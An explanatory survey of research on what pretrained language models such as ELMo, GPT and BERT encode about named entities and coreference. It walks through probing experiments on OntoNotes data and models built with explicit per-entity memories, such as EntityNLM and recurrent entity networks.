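# Entity and Coreference Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models, and Proposals for Explicit Entity Memories

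## What entities, coreference and probes are

Developers pretrain a language model by having a neural network predict words in a very large body of text, before any training on a particular task such as answering questions. Nothing in pretraining marks who or what the text is about. Yet most of what people want from a text concerns particular people, places, organisations and things, which writers refer to by full name at first, then by a shorter name, a description or a pronoun. Word prediction alone may give a model usable information about them, or designers may have to build in a separate part to hold it. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have argued over this since the first widely used pretrained models appeared in 2018.

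### Entities and mentions

Most of the vocabulary comes from linguistics, and two invented sentences are enough to introduce it:

> Anna Keller sold her bicycle to Tom Brandt. He rode it to Geneva the next morning.

An entity is a person, place, organisation or thing that a writer talks about. The example has four, not counting the time expression: Anna Keller, Tom Brandt, the bicycle and Geneva. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an entity, and the example has seven: "Anna Keller", "her", "her bicycle", "Tom Brandt", "He", "it" and "Geneva". One mention can sit inside another, as "her" sits inside "her bicycle".

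Two mentions corefer when they refer to the same entity, and all the mentions of one entity form a coreference chain. "Tom Brandt" and "He" make one chain, "Anna Keller" and "her" another, and "her bicycle" and "it" a third. An entity mentioned only once, such as Geneva, is a singleton. The antecedent of a pronoun or description is the earlier mention it refers back to, so "Tom Brandt" is the antecedent of "He". Coreference resolution is the task of finding the mentions in a text and grouping them into chains.

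Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in their textbook chapter *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* that a reader of such a passage builds a discourse model, a mental record of the entities in the text with their properties and relations. The first mention of an entity adds an entry to the record, and later mentions retrieve that entry. Not every noun phrase adds an entry. After "Janet doesn't have a car", a writer cannot go on with "It is a Toyota", because the first sentence doesn't add a car to the record.

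Grammar often narrows down the possible antecedents of a pronoun. "He" is singular and masculine, which rules out Anna and the bicycle, so a reader can get it right without understanding the sale. In other cases grammar doesn't help. Jurafsky and Martin cite a well-known pair of sentences in which a city council denies demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". "They" can refer to the demonstrators or to the council, since English allows a plural pronoun for a singular noun that names a group of people. To tell which is meant, a reader has to know how councils and demonstrators tend to behave.

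### Four kinds of information about an entity

The simplest thing a model might register about an entity is its type, such as person for Tom Brandt or place for Geneva. The type can depend on context. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", an example from *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), Disney is an organisation, but elsewhere the same name refers to a man. Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each with its type. Tenney and colleagues used an easier version, in which the classifier is told which words form the name and supplies only the label.

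Coreference is the relation between mentions in a text that refer to the same entity. Recognizing it is different from knowing about the entity, since a reader who has never heard of Anna Keller can still tell that "her" refers to Keller.

A model might also hold information about which real-world individual an entity is. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Washington" may be the US state, the capital city or George Washington. Choosing among these takes a step beyond sorting mentions into chains. That step, entity linking, matches the entity in the text to an entry in a list of real individuals, most often a Wikipedia page.

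Last, there is the entity's current state. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, a doctoral thesis, defines an entity's state as the collection of all its attributes with their values: where it is, who owns it, how old it is. In the example the bicycle changes owner in the first sentence and place in the second. Toshniwal's own illustration is a plot summary of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, in which the Ring passes from Bilbo to Frodo. Two abilities come in here. Binding is representing which attribute belongs to which entity, so that the bicycle ends up with Tom and not with Anna. Entity tracking is keeping the state up to date as the text reports changes. (Toshniwal uses "entity tracking" for coreference as well, but notes that most authors keep the term for states.)

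A model can easily have one of these kinds of information without another. A capital letter and a familiar first name may be enough to identify Tom Brandt as a person, but they don't show who "He" refers to. A model could store many facts about George Washington's life and still fail to track where he currently is in a story. Evidence that a model has one kind of information is therefore weak evidence that it has another, and some of the disagreement in the literature arises because papers present results about one kind as results about "entities" in general.

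### OntoNotes and the CoNLL-2012 data

To test for any of this, researchers need texts in which people have marked the right answers. For English they have mostly used OntoNotes, a corpus that BBN Technologies and four American universities built with US defence research money. In *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues (2012) put its size at roughly 1.5 million words of English, 800,000 of Chinese and 300,000 of Arabic. The English part draws on newswire, broadcast news, talk shows, web text, telephone calls and a translation of the New Testament.

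The OntoNotes annotators labelled names and values with eighteen types. Eleven are for names, such as person, organisation, language and "countries, cities, states", and seven are for values, such as dates and sums of money. For coreference, they linked names, descriptions and pronouns that refer to the same thing. They occasionally linked a verb too, as when "grew" in one sentence and "the strong growth" in the next describe the same event. They did not link "New York" to "a large city" in "New York is a large city", because the second phrase describes New York and does not refer to it again. Each chain of linked mentions stays within one document, and the annotators split very long documents, such as whole talk shows, into parts with separate chains.

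OntoNotes has labels for entity type and coreference. It has no labels for which individual a name refers to or how an entity's state changes, so tests of those need other data.

The version that most coreference studies use comes from a 2012 competition at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), in which every team trained and tested a system on the same texts. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) reports that the English data have about 1.6 million words, with 1.3 million for training, 160,000 for development and 170,000 for the final test. They contain 194,480 mentions in 44,221 chains, about 4.4 per chain. Pronouns make up 43% of the mentions in the training part, so a coreference score on these data depends heavily on pronouns. The data contain no singletons, so if the bicycle sentences were in the corpus, "Geneva" would have a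 type label but no coreference label.

The marked answers are not perfect either. The OntoNotes project aimed for 90% agreement between annotators on every layer of annotation. Pradhan and colleagues report that agreement on English coreference between two independent annotators was 78 to 89 out of 100, depending on the kind of text, before a third person settled the differences. In a sample of 15,000 disagreements, about a quarter came from ambiguous passages and about a quarter from annotator error.

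### From word vectors to contextualisers

A neural network works on numbers, so each word must first be converted into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Older methods give each word one fixed, or static, vector. A common example is GloVe, from Stanford University, which derives vectors, often of 300 numbers, from how frequently words occur near one another in a large collection of text. "Washington" has the same static vector in a sentence about the president as in one about the state, and "He" has the same vector whoever it refers to.

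*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "contextualiser" for a network that gives each word a vector that depends on the surrounding text. This vector is called a contextual vector. Unlike the static vector, the contextual vector for "He" in the bicycle example could in principle carry the information that "He" is Tom Brandt.

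A contextualiser processes text in stages called layers. It starts with one context-free vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The first layer computes a new vector for each token, drawing on the vectors at other positions as well. Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it. A twelve-layer network therefore produces twelve contextual vectors for "He". These may carry different information, so many studies test every layer separately.

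Three contextualisers dominated the early work, and all of them are tiny by the standards of 2026.

- ELMo, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, joins two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time: one runs forwards and predicts the next word, the other runs backwards and predicts the previous one. The original has two layers. Its training text was newswire with the sentences in shuffled order, so a pronoun would hardly ever have followed the sentence that held its antecedent.
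- The first GPT, from OpenAI, is a transformer, a network in which each position can draw directly on distant ones. It has twelve layers and learned to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Because it runs only from left to right, its vector for a word contains nothing from the words that come after.
- BERT, from Google, is a transformer with twelve layers in its base version and twenty-four in its large one, which learned from books and the English Wikipedia. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, explain, its training hides a word in the middle of a text and has the network guess it from the words on both sides.

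### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors to predict some property of the text, such as whether "He" refers to Tom Brandt. Researchers use probes because they cannot tell what information a vector holds by looking at its several hundred numbers. If a classifier this simple can learn to make the prediction from the vectors alone, the vectors must contain the information or something closely correlated with it.

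The coreference probe of Liu and colleagues is a good one to follow through. The researchers run the contextualiser over texts from the CoNLL-2012 data and save the vectors from one layer. They freeze the model, meaning that none of its own numbers may change from then on; otherwise the test would measure what the model can learn from the marked answers and not what pretraining left in it. Then they take pairs of words, some from the same chain and some not, and train the probe to tell which is which. The probe for a pair with vectors *w*₁ and *w*₂ receives

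*x* = [*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₁ ⊙ *w*₂],

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. With the 768-number vectors of BERT's base version, *x* has 2,304 numbers. The product matters because the probe is linear: it multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is high enough. Given only the two vectors side by side, it could add up clues about each word on its own but could not register how well the two match.

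After training the probe, the researchers score it on texts they did not use for training. They repeat the training and scoring for each layer and each contextualiser.

A probe's score means little by itself, because the probe can often find the answer from the words alone. For example, a probe with no access to context could learn that "Anna" and "He" seldom corefer. Researchers therefore train the same probe on vectors that ignore context and call the result the lexical baseline. Liu and colleagues used GloVe vectors for this baseline. Tenney and colleagues mostly used each model's own context-free input vectors, so their comparison comes closer to measuring what the layers add. In both designs, the gain over the baseline is the part of the score that comes from context.

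Researchers keep the probe small so that a high score reflects information in the vectors rather than what the probe itself has learned, though they disagree on how small it should be. Bau Lab's *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability*, a tutorial from a university research group, explains that high accuracy means a simple classifier can extract the information, but leaves open whether the model uses it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which researchers change the model's internal vectors and observe how its output changes.

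### Accuracy, F1 and chance

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and whether an accuracy is good depends on how many of the pairs are true. For each true pair, Liu and colleagues made one false pair by keeping the later word and replacing the earlier one with a random word from a different chain. Half the pairs are then true, so a probe that guesses, or that always answers yes, scores 50%, which is called the chance level.

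Tenney and colleagues instead took as false pairs all the pairs of mentions that the annotators had not linked. When false pairs are far more numerous than true ones, accuracy misleads. Suppose that 10 pairs in 100 corefer. A probe that always answers no is right 90% of the time and has found nothing. The F1 score, which Tenney and colleagues report, avoids this by combining two other measures. Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true pairs that it finds:

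F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a probe predicts yes for 12 of the 100 pairs and 8 of those predictions are correct, it has a precision of 67%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 73. Its accuracy is 94%. The probe that always predicts no finds no true pairs, so its F1 is zero. Accuracy and F1 also have different chance levels. When half the pairs are true, always predicting yes gives an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67. An F1 from one study therefore can't be compared directly with an accuracy from another, even when both studies tested the same model on the same corpus.

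### The two views

Liu and colleagues argued in 2019 that pretraining leaves little usable information about entities and coreference in a model's vectors, and that designers should add explicit representations of entities. One example is an entity memory, a part of the model that holds a separate vector or record for each entity. The opposing view is that ordinary pretraining already supplies the information and the model needs no special part to hold it.

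The two sides interpret the same probe scores differently. They also disagree about whether the vector for "He" reflects a link to Tom Brandt or only that the word is masculine and singular, and about whether a model can tell which Washington a text is about. They dispute whether models track state, which means binding attributes to the right entities and updating them when a later sentence changes the facts. The practical question is whether a model with a separate store for entities does better than one without.

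## The view that pretrained representations carry little about entities

Liu and colleagues drew their conclusion about entities from a much broader study of what linguistic information pretraining leaves in a model's vectors. They ran seventeen probing tasks (sixteen, according to the abstract of the conference version) on six contextualisers. Three were forms of ELMo: the original, a deeper one with four recurrent layers, and one with a six-layer transformer in place of the recurrent networks. The other three were the first GPT and the base and large versions of BERT. For every task they trained a separate linear probe on each layer of each model, plus one on GloVe vectors as the lexical baseline.

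Most of the results were good. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated newspaper text, a linear probe on one layer of the four-layer ELMo labelled 97.3% of words with the correct part of speech, compared with 98.0% for the best earlier system. The abstract reports that such probes rival specialised systems on many tasks but "fail on tasks requiring fine-grained linguistic knowledge", such as finding the phrases that a word like "and" joins. The abstract does not mention entities. The case that the representations carry little about entities rests on two of the seventeen tasks, coreference and named entity recognition, where the scores fall short in different ways.

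### Coreference: little gain from context

The coreference probe takes two word vectors and their elementwise product as input. Half of the pairs corefer, so random guessing is 50% accurate. With GloVe vectors, the probe reaches 72.96%. Repeated words probably account for much of this gain over guessing. Two occurrences of "he" in one document often refer to the same man, and GloVe gives both the same vector. Their product therefore contains no negative numbers, a pattern that a linear probe can learn.

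The original ELMo does not beat this baseline. Its input layer, which ignores context, scores 72.89%. The first contextual layer scores 71.33% and the second 68.46%, so the probe does worse on layers that mix in more context. The four-layer ELMo's score also drops at every layer, from 73.57% at the input to 68.36% at the top.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for declines of this kind. They measured how well each ELMo layer predicted neighbouring words, the original pretraining task. In the recurrent versions, the higher layers were better at this and worse on the probing tasks. They suggest that because a vector has a fixed size, a layer that specialises in predicting the next and previous words has less room for other information. A vector tuned to predict what follows "he" may lose some of the information that identifies the word as "he", which the probe relied on.

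GPT and BERT do better. GPT's best layer scores 76.05%, BERT-base's scores 76.88%, and BERT-large's, layer 21 of 24, scores 81.14%. The table gives scores on both entity tasks for each model's context-free input layer and its best contextual layer, using accuracy for coreference and F1 for names.

| Vectors | Coreference: input layer | Coreference: best contextual layer | Names: input layer | Names: best contextual layer |
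|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.96 | – | 53.22 | – |
| ELMo, original | 72.89 | 71.33 | 64.39 | 82.85 |
| ELMo, four-layer | 73.57 | 72.93 | 63.96 | 82.06 |
| ELMo, transformer | 72.50 | 73.03 | 64.23 | 81.21 |
| GPT | 72.58 | 76.05 | 46.29 | 58.14 |
| BERT-base | 74.93 | 76.88 | 53.50 | 82.71 |
| BERT-large | 73.75 | 81.14 | 53.95 | 84.44 |

The researchers also trained probes on a weighted mixture of all the layers, with the weights learned for the task. These probes could draw on information spread over several layers, but the mixture barely helped. BERT-large went from 81.14% to 81.16%, and BERT-base from 76.88% to 77.88%.

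### How grammar compares

These numbers look poor mainly because the same probes do so well on grammar. In syntactic arc classification, the probe receives two grammatically linked words from a sentence and has to name the link. Given "Keller" and "sold", it should answer that the first is the subject of the second. On the Penn Treebank, GloVe scores 77.54% on this task, not far from its coreference score, and BERT-large scores 96.18%.

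Since the two baselines differ a little, the fairest measure is the share of GloVe's errors that the contextual vectors remove. For coreference it is

(81.14 − 72.96) / (100 − 72.96) = 8.18 / 27.04 ≈ 30%,

and for syntactic arc classification it is

(96.18 − 77.54) / (100 − 77.54) = 18.64 / 22.46 ≈ 83%.

The two tasks are not perfectly matched, though, because classification starts from two linked words, while the coreference probe predicts whether a link exists. The paper also includes yes-or-no versions of the grammatical tasks, called arc prediction, and the same calculation gives a smaller contrast for them. In the table, "semantic" refers to relations of meaning within a sentence, such as who did something and to what.

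| Task | GloVe | BERT-large, best layer | GloVe's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic arc classification | 77.54 | 96.18 | 83% |
| Semantic arc classification | 71.84 | 93.86 | 78% |
| Semantic arc prediction | 68.94 | 88.14 | 62% |
| Syntactic arc prediction | 74.14 | 89.62 | 60% |
| Coreference | 72.96 | 81.14 | 30% |

Compared with the yes-or-no tasks, coreference gains about half as much from context, rather than a little over a third as much. The gap is still wide, and it is wider for the original ELMo, which removes 58% of GloVe's errors on syntactic arc prediction and none on coreference. Distance may be part of the reason, since the grammatical and semantic links all lie within one sentence, while a pronoun's antecedent is often in an earlier one.

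### Names: a large gain, but short of the best systems

For named entity recognition, the paper uses CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news stories with marked names. The probe goes through a text word by word and must both find and label the names.

Context helps a great deal here. GloVe scores 53.22, the original ELMo 82.85 and BERT-large 84.44. BERT-large closes two thirds of the gap between GloVe and a perfect score, more than it does on either of the arc prediction tasks. Some of ELMo's gain comes from its input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters and so can use capitals and typical endings even in an unfamiliar surname. That layer alone, which uses no context, scores 64.39.

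GPT is the exception, with 58.14 at its best layer. OpenAI trained it on lowercased text, which removes one of the best clues to a name in English. The surname "Brown" and the colour "brown", for example, become identical. GPT's coreference score is close to BERT-base's, which also suggests that its difficulty with names comes from the missing capitals. The 58.14 is therefore poor evidence about what models in general learn from pretraining.

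The complaint about names is based on the large gap between the probes and earlier systems, but some of that gap must come from the difference between their classifiers. The best earlier system without pretraining scored 91.38, about seven points above BERT-large's best layer. That system was a full network trained for this one task. The probe is a linear classifier that labels each word from its vector alone, without using the labels it has given to neighbouring words, which makes a name like "Bank of England" hard to mark correctly.

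### The conclusion and the proposed remedy

Liu and colleagues concluded from these two tasks that pretrained contextualisers capture little transferable information about entities and coreference. "Transferable" here means that a simple model trained for some other purpose can use the information, so a vector may still hold information that is not transferable.

The conclusion is plausible given the paper's general account of pretraining, in which contextualisers acquire linguistic features incidentally, when those features help with guessing words. Grammar helps with nearly every word, since it decides whether a noun or a verb can come next, but knowing that "He" is Tom Brandt and not another man helps with far fewer. On this account, there is no reason to expect a model to keep a careful record of entities unless its designers give it one.

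Liu and colleagues therefore suggest, as future work, adding explicit representations of entities to pretrained contextualisers. They cite three works from 2017 as examples, all older than ELMo, GPT and BERT. Ji and colleagues' language model keeps a vector for each entity in a text. The model by Yang and colleagues can produce a word by referring back to an entity or to an item in a list. The model by Bosselut and colleagues simulates how the steps of a recipe change the ingredients.

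Other researchers interpreted the evidence of the time similarly. Liu and colleagues point to the edge-probing study by Tenney and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time and also found that contextual vectors help more with syntax than with meaning. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) gives a similar summary of that study, with coreference as the example of a task that improved little. It also cites results from LAMBADA, a test in which a model reads a passage from a novel and guesses the last word. Hoang, Wiseman and Rush had raised accuracy on LAMBADA from 55.69% to 59.23% by also training a reading model to track entities. This evidence is more practical because it concerns what a model can do rather than what a probe can find in it. It suggests that the reading model had not learned enough about entities without the extra training, but it doesn't show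 whether a larger pretrained model would have the same gap.

### A larger probe finds more about names

An experiment in the same paper poses the most serious difficulty for this conclusion. A linear probe can fail because the vector lacks the information, or because the information is there in a form that no weighted sum can extract. To distinguish these possibilities, Liu and colleagues tried stronger probes on the original ELMo for four tasks. Two of the tasks, named entity recognition and grammatical error detection, had the largest gaps between the linear probe and the best earlier systems. The other two required very specific knowledge of syntax.

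One of the stronger probes was a network with a hidden layer, which can combine the numbers in a vector in more complicated ways but still processes one word at a time. Another put a small recurrent network in front of the linear classifier, which can use the surrounding vectors and learn from the labeled examples what context the task needs. If only the recurrent probe does well, ELMo's vector for the word probably lacked the information and the probe got it from elsewhere in the sentence. If the hidden-layer probe does about as well, the information was already in the word's own vector.

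On the two syntactic tasks, the recurrent probe was far ahead, and the authors concluded that pretraining had not captured what those tasks need. On named entity recognition, both probes clearly beat the linear one and scored about the same, which the authors took to mean that "the probing model simply needed more capacity". They also trained a much larger probe, a two-layer bidirectional recurrent network with a 1,024-unit hidden layer on top, to estimate the best score possible from these vectors.

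This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion about entities. By the paper's own test, ELMo's vectors contain much of the information needed to recognise names, but a linear probe cannot extract all of it. One can still say that the information is not very "transferable", if that means available to the simplest classifier. But the case for building in a separate entity representation is much weaker if the only problem is that the classifier was too simple.

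Recent work on much larger models supports the same reading. *ToMMeR* (2025) describes a small add-on that finds entity mentions from the vectors of a frozen large language model. It scores how well pairs of words match, adds a linear score for individual words, and combines these into a probability that a stretch of text is a mention. It has fewer than 300,000 parameters and uses about as much computation as one more attention head, the component that lets one position in a transformer draw on another. The add-on finds where a mention begins and ends but does not classify the entity by type, so it covers only half of named entity recognition. A probe restricted to one word at a time is at its greatest disadvantage on that half.

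### The coreference test was narrower than it looks

The follow-up's four tasks did not include coreference. The paper gives no earlier best score for coreference pairs, so there was no gap of the kind that qualified named entity recognition. The weakest result in the case for entity memories was therefore not checked with a stronger probe in the paper.

The later paper *Exploring Span Representations in Neural Coreference Resolution* (Kahardipraja, Vyshnevska and Loáiciga, 2020) used the same corpus and method of making false pairs as Liu and colleagues, but gave its probe a hidden layer of 1,024 units. This probe scored 91.47% on the last layer of a frozen BERT-large and 90.37% on that of a frozen BERT-base. The linear probes of Liu and colleagues had scored 79.35% and 76.78% on those layers, so the error rate fell by more than half. Fine-tuning BERT on coreference added only two or three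 points more.

Besides adding a hidden layer, the 2020 probe received whole mentions and learned which words in them to attend to. According to Kahardipraja and colleagues, the earlier test covered only single-word mentions. None of the three chains in the bicycle example would have supplied a pair, since each contains a longer mention ("Anna Keller", "Tom Brandt" or "her bicycle"). Full names and descriptions give a probe more information, some of it unrelated to context, as when "Tom Brandt" occurs twice. The study has no lexical baseline built on static vectors, so we cannot tell how much BERT's use of context contributed to the 91%. It does show that a small classifier can score above 81% with BERT-large.

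The models may also have processed only one sentence at a time. The instructions for *contextual-repr-analysis*, the code that Liu and colleagues released, have users compute the word vectors in advance from a file with one sentence per line. This does no harm in the worked example, part-of-speech tagging, but it would matter a great deal for coreference. If the researchers prepared the coreference data in the same way, the vector for "He" in the bicycle example would come from "He rode it to Geneva the next morning" alone. No model could put Tom Brandt into that vector, however good its pretraining. The probe would be comparing words from two sentences that were processed separately, with almost nothing but grammatical clues to link them.

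### The scores were already rising with size

BERT-large's coreference scores rise mostly in the later layers, a pattern that an average or a single best score would hide. They stay between about 73% and 76% through the first seventeen layers, hardly better than the input layer. They then rise to 77.85% at layer 18, 80.47% at layer 19 and 81.14% at layer 21, before falling to 79.35% at the top layer. Syntactic arc classification peaks earlier, at layer 16, and has dropped about two points by layer 21, so grammatical information becomes harder to extract in the same layers where coreference improves. BERT-base has only twelve layers and shows no comparable rise.

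Coreference gained more from a larger model than any other pairwise ability the paper measured. Moving from BERT-base to BERT-large removes 18% of the remaining coreference errors, compared with between 6% and 11% on the grammatical and semantic tasks about pairs of words.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained BERT on the full coreference resolution task. *BERT for Coreference Resolution* (2019) reports gains over earlier systems of 3.9 F1 points on OntoNotes and 11.5 on GAP, a dataset of ambiguous pronouns. BERT-large was better than BERT-base or ELMo at distinguishing related entities, such as a president and a chief executive. Kahardipraja and colleagues, however, describe BERT's contribution to coreference resolution as marginal. The training also changed BERT's weights, so these gains do not isolate what BERT had learned in pretraining. Besides being larger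 than ELMo, BERT had the advantage of pretraining on passages of up to 512 word pieces rather than single sentences.

Liu and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining text matters. They pretrained the original ELMo design on the small Penn Treebank and compared it with the usual version, pretrained on about a billion words. Averaged over a range of probing tasks, the best single layer scored 66.5 with the small corpus and 79.1 with the large one. This average is not specific to coreference, but together with the difference between the two BERTs, it suggests that a larger model trained on more text could be an alternative to an entity memory. The paper did not compare the two approaches.

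## Language models built to keep a vector for each entity in a text

The models that Liu and colleagues cited as examples of explicit entity representations change each entity's vector as the text goes on. After the two bicycle sentences, such a model would hold vectors for Anna Keller, Tom Brandt, the bicycle and Geneva, and it would start afresh with the next text. (Memories of facts about the real world, which stay the same from text to text, are a different design.)

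*Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2017) introduced EntityNLM, the easiest of these models to follow step by step.

### EntityNLM step by step

An ordinary recurrent language model reads one word at a time and carries along a hidden state, a vector that summarises the words so far. From the hidden state it computes a probability for every word that could come next. EntityNLM does this too, but it also attaches three variables to each word:

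- *R* is 1 if the word belongs to a mention and 0 if it does not.
- *E* is the number of the entity that the mention refers to, counting entities in order of first appearance.
- *L* is the number of words left in the mention, including the current one. The maximum is 25.

In the bicycle example the variables take these values:

| | Anna | Keller | sold | her | bicycle | to | Tom | Brandt | He | rode | it |
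|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *E* | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | 2 |
| *L* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The word "her" counts only as part of "her bicycle", because Ji and colleagues kept only the outer mention when one sat inside another.

The model fills in the variables before it produces the word. At the start of the second sentence, it first computes the probability that a mention begins here. If one does, the model chooses among the entities it already has and one new entity. With *h* for the hidden state and *e*ᵢ for the vector of entity *i*, the probability of choosing entity *i* is proportional to

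exp(*h*ᵀ*We*ᵢ + *w*ᵀ*f*ᵢ).

The first term, with its learned matrix *W*, measures how well the entity fits the context. The second depends on how far back the entity was last mentioned. A new entity has no earlier mention, so its distance term is zero. Its vector is a random one close to a learned average for entities, which lets the model score it in the same way as the others. If the scores are 0.5 for Anna, 1 for the bicycle, 2 for Tom and 0.5 for someone new, Tom's probability is about 55%.

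The model next predicts the length of the mention and then the word itself. To score the possible words, it adds a transformed copy of the chosen entity's vector to the hidden state. If Tom's vector encodes that "Tom" is a man's name, this can make "He" more likely than "She". For words outside mentions, the model adds the vector of the most recently mentioned entity, so Tom's vector also affects the prediction of "rode".

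After each word of a mention, the model updates the vector of that entity and leaves all the others alone:

δ = σ(*h*ᵀ*W*_δ*e*)

*u* = δ*e* + (1 − δ)*h*

*e*_new = *u* / ‖*u*‖

Here *h* is the hidden state after the word, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, δ, is called a gate and sets how much of the old vector remains. The last line rescales the vector to length 1. Take vectors of only two numbers, with an old entity vector of (1, 0), a hidden state of (0, 1) and a gate of 0.7. Then

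*u* = 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3).

The length of *u* is √0.58, or about 0.76, so the new vector is about (0.92, 0.39). A second update with the same gate and hidden state would give about (0.75, 0.67). Each update mixes the hidden state into the vector, so the share of older information shrinks unless the gate stays close to 1.

The timing of the update limits what the vector can record. At "it" in "He rode it to Geneva", the model updates the bicycle's vector from the words so far, which don't include "Geneva". The new location can enter the vector only at the bicycle's next mention, and only if the hidden state still carries that information.

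EntityNLM must be trained on text with coreference labels, which supply the values of its three variables. Ji and colleagues used the English CoNLL-2012 data, about a million words after their preparation. The model does not need labels at test time. To estimate the probability of an unlabelled document, they sampled 100 possible ways of dividing it into mentions and entities and took a weighted average. But the need for labels in training makes the method hard to combine with pretraining, since nobody has marked coreference by hand in billions of words.

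### What EntityNLM gained

Ji and colleagues first measured perplexity, the standard score for word prediction. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better. EntityNLM scored 131.64 on the CoNLL-2012 test texts, compared with 134.79 for a plain recurrent model and 138.37 for a model that counts five-word sequences. EntityNLM's score is 2.3% lower than the plain recurrent model's, and only EntityNLM was trained with coreference labels.

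The second test was coreference resolution. An existing system, CORT, generated up to 100 alternative analyses of each document, and EntityNLM selected the one that was most probable together with the text. This raised the CoNLL score, an average of three F1 measures of how well the predicted chains match the annotated ones, from 62.93 to 64.00. The one-point gain is respectable because EntityNLM could correct at most one link per document, since each alternative differed from CORT's own answer in the antecedent of a single mention.

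The best result came from predicting which entity a writer would mention next in short stories by crowdworkers about ten everyday situations, such as taking a flight or grocery shopping. The model has to choose from the entities mentioned so far or answer that a new one comes next. For example, a story about a flat bicycle tyre stops at "The first thing I did was remove the", and the correct choice is the tyre.

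| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "new entity" | 31.08% |
| Linear model using recency and frequency of mention | 45.34% |
| Best earlier model | 62.65% |
| EntityNLM | 74.23% |
| People (majority of 20) | 77.35% |

EntityNLM comes within about three points of human performance. The comparison with the earlier model is a little unfair, because that model had a slightly different task and Ji and colleagues had to convert its answers. It is also unclear how much of EntityNLM's success is due to the entity vectors, because the score for each entity also uses distance, and the paper does not test a version without the distance term or one with vectors that never change. The 45.34% score for recency and frequency does show that those two cues are not enough.

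### What other models store, and when they change it

The document model in *Reference-Aware Language Models* (Yang, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) is simpler. It stores the hidden state at an entity's latest mention and overwrites it at the next one. In the numerical example, the new vector would be (0, 1), and information from the old one would remain only to the extent that the hidden state preserved it. The model also treats every mention as a single word.

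Yang and colleagues trained their model on news articles and measured perplexity separately for words that were mentions, about a tenth of the total. On those words, perplexity fell from 43.86 for a plain recurrent model to 28.56, and over all words it fell from 33.08 to 30.42. These gains came from the best version, which started from the weights of the trained plain model and so had more training than its baseline. Without those starting weights, the model was still much better than the baseline on mentions, at 32.07, but slightly worse on other words. More importantly, according to Ji and colleagues, who cite correspondence with Yang, the evaluation supplied the entity information at test time, so the model did not have to work out which entity was which.

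Kobayashi, Okazaki and Inui (2017), in *A Neural Language Model for Dynamically Representing the Meanings of Unknown Words*, deliberately supplied coreference information by replacing every mention in the OntoNotes texts with a numbered placeholder. Mentions of the same entity shared a number, so a model could learn about an entity only from the text itself. Their model builds each entity's vector from the sentences where the entity has appeared, using the words on both sides of the placeholder. For example, a sentence about riding a bicycle to Geneva would add the destination to the bicycle's vector before the next sentence began.

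Perplexity fell from 64.8 to 60.7 overall, from 48.0 to 34.0 on entities that the text had already mentioned, and from 128.6 to 106.8 on the words directly after an entity. The vectors therefore helped predict both which entity would come up and what the text would say about it. Replacing names with placeholders probably exaggerates the benefit, because an ordinary model can learn a lot from names.

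Overall perplexity improved by 6% for Kobayashi and colleagues and by 8% for Yang and colleagues, but by only 2.3% for EntityNLM, which had to infer coreference at test time. The three studies used different texts and baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an entity store helps most when the hard part, deciding whom a word like "He" refers to, has already been done for the model.

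Two other designs are closer to entity tracking than to coreference. The recurrent entity network of Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, has a fixed number of slots, usually between 5 and 20. Each slot has a key, which stays the same after training, and a content vector, which changes as the model reads. After every sentence the model computes a gate for each slot:

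*g*ⱼ = σ(*s*ᵀ*h*ⱼ + *s*ᵀ*w*ⱼ),

where *s* is the vector for the sentence, *h*ⱼ the content of slot *j* and *w*ⱼ its key. A slot can therefore change because the sentence matches its key or because it matches its content. Henaff and colleagues illustrate the point with two sentences: Mary picks up a ball, then Mary goes to the garden. The second sentence does not mention the ball. But if the ball's slot already records that Mary has it, the content term can open the gate, and the ball moves to the garden too. EntityNLM could not make this update, because it changes only the entity that the text is mentioning.

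The recurrent entity network learns from stories paired with questions and answers, without coreference labels. It was the first model to get below 5% error on every task in bAbI, a set of twenty artificial question-answering tasks, after training on 10,000 examples of each. With 1,000 examples per task, it failed fifteen of the twenty, while an older memory model that keeps the whole text failed eleven.

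It is less certain that the slots hold entities. Henaff and colleagues also tried a version that ties each slot to a particular word, such as "Mary" or "milk". This made the memory easier to inspect but did not improve the answers, and it made them worse on some tasks. In one story, the tied slots for people and objects held the right locations, while the slots for the rooms held nothing useful. The model had not learned to record who was in a room, probably because no question in that task asked about it.

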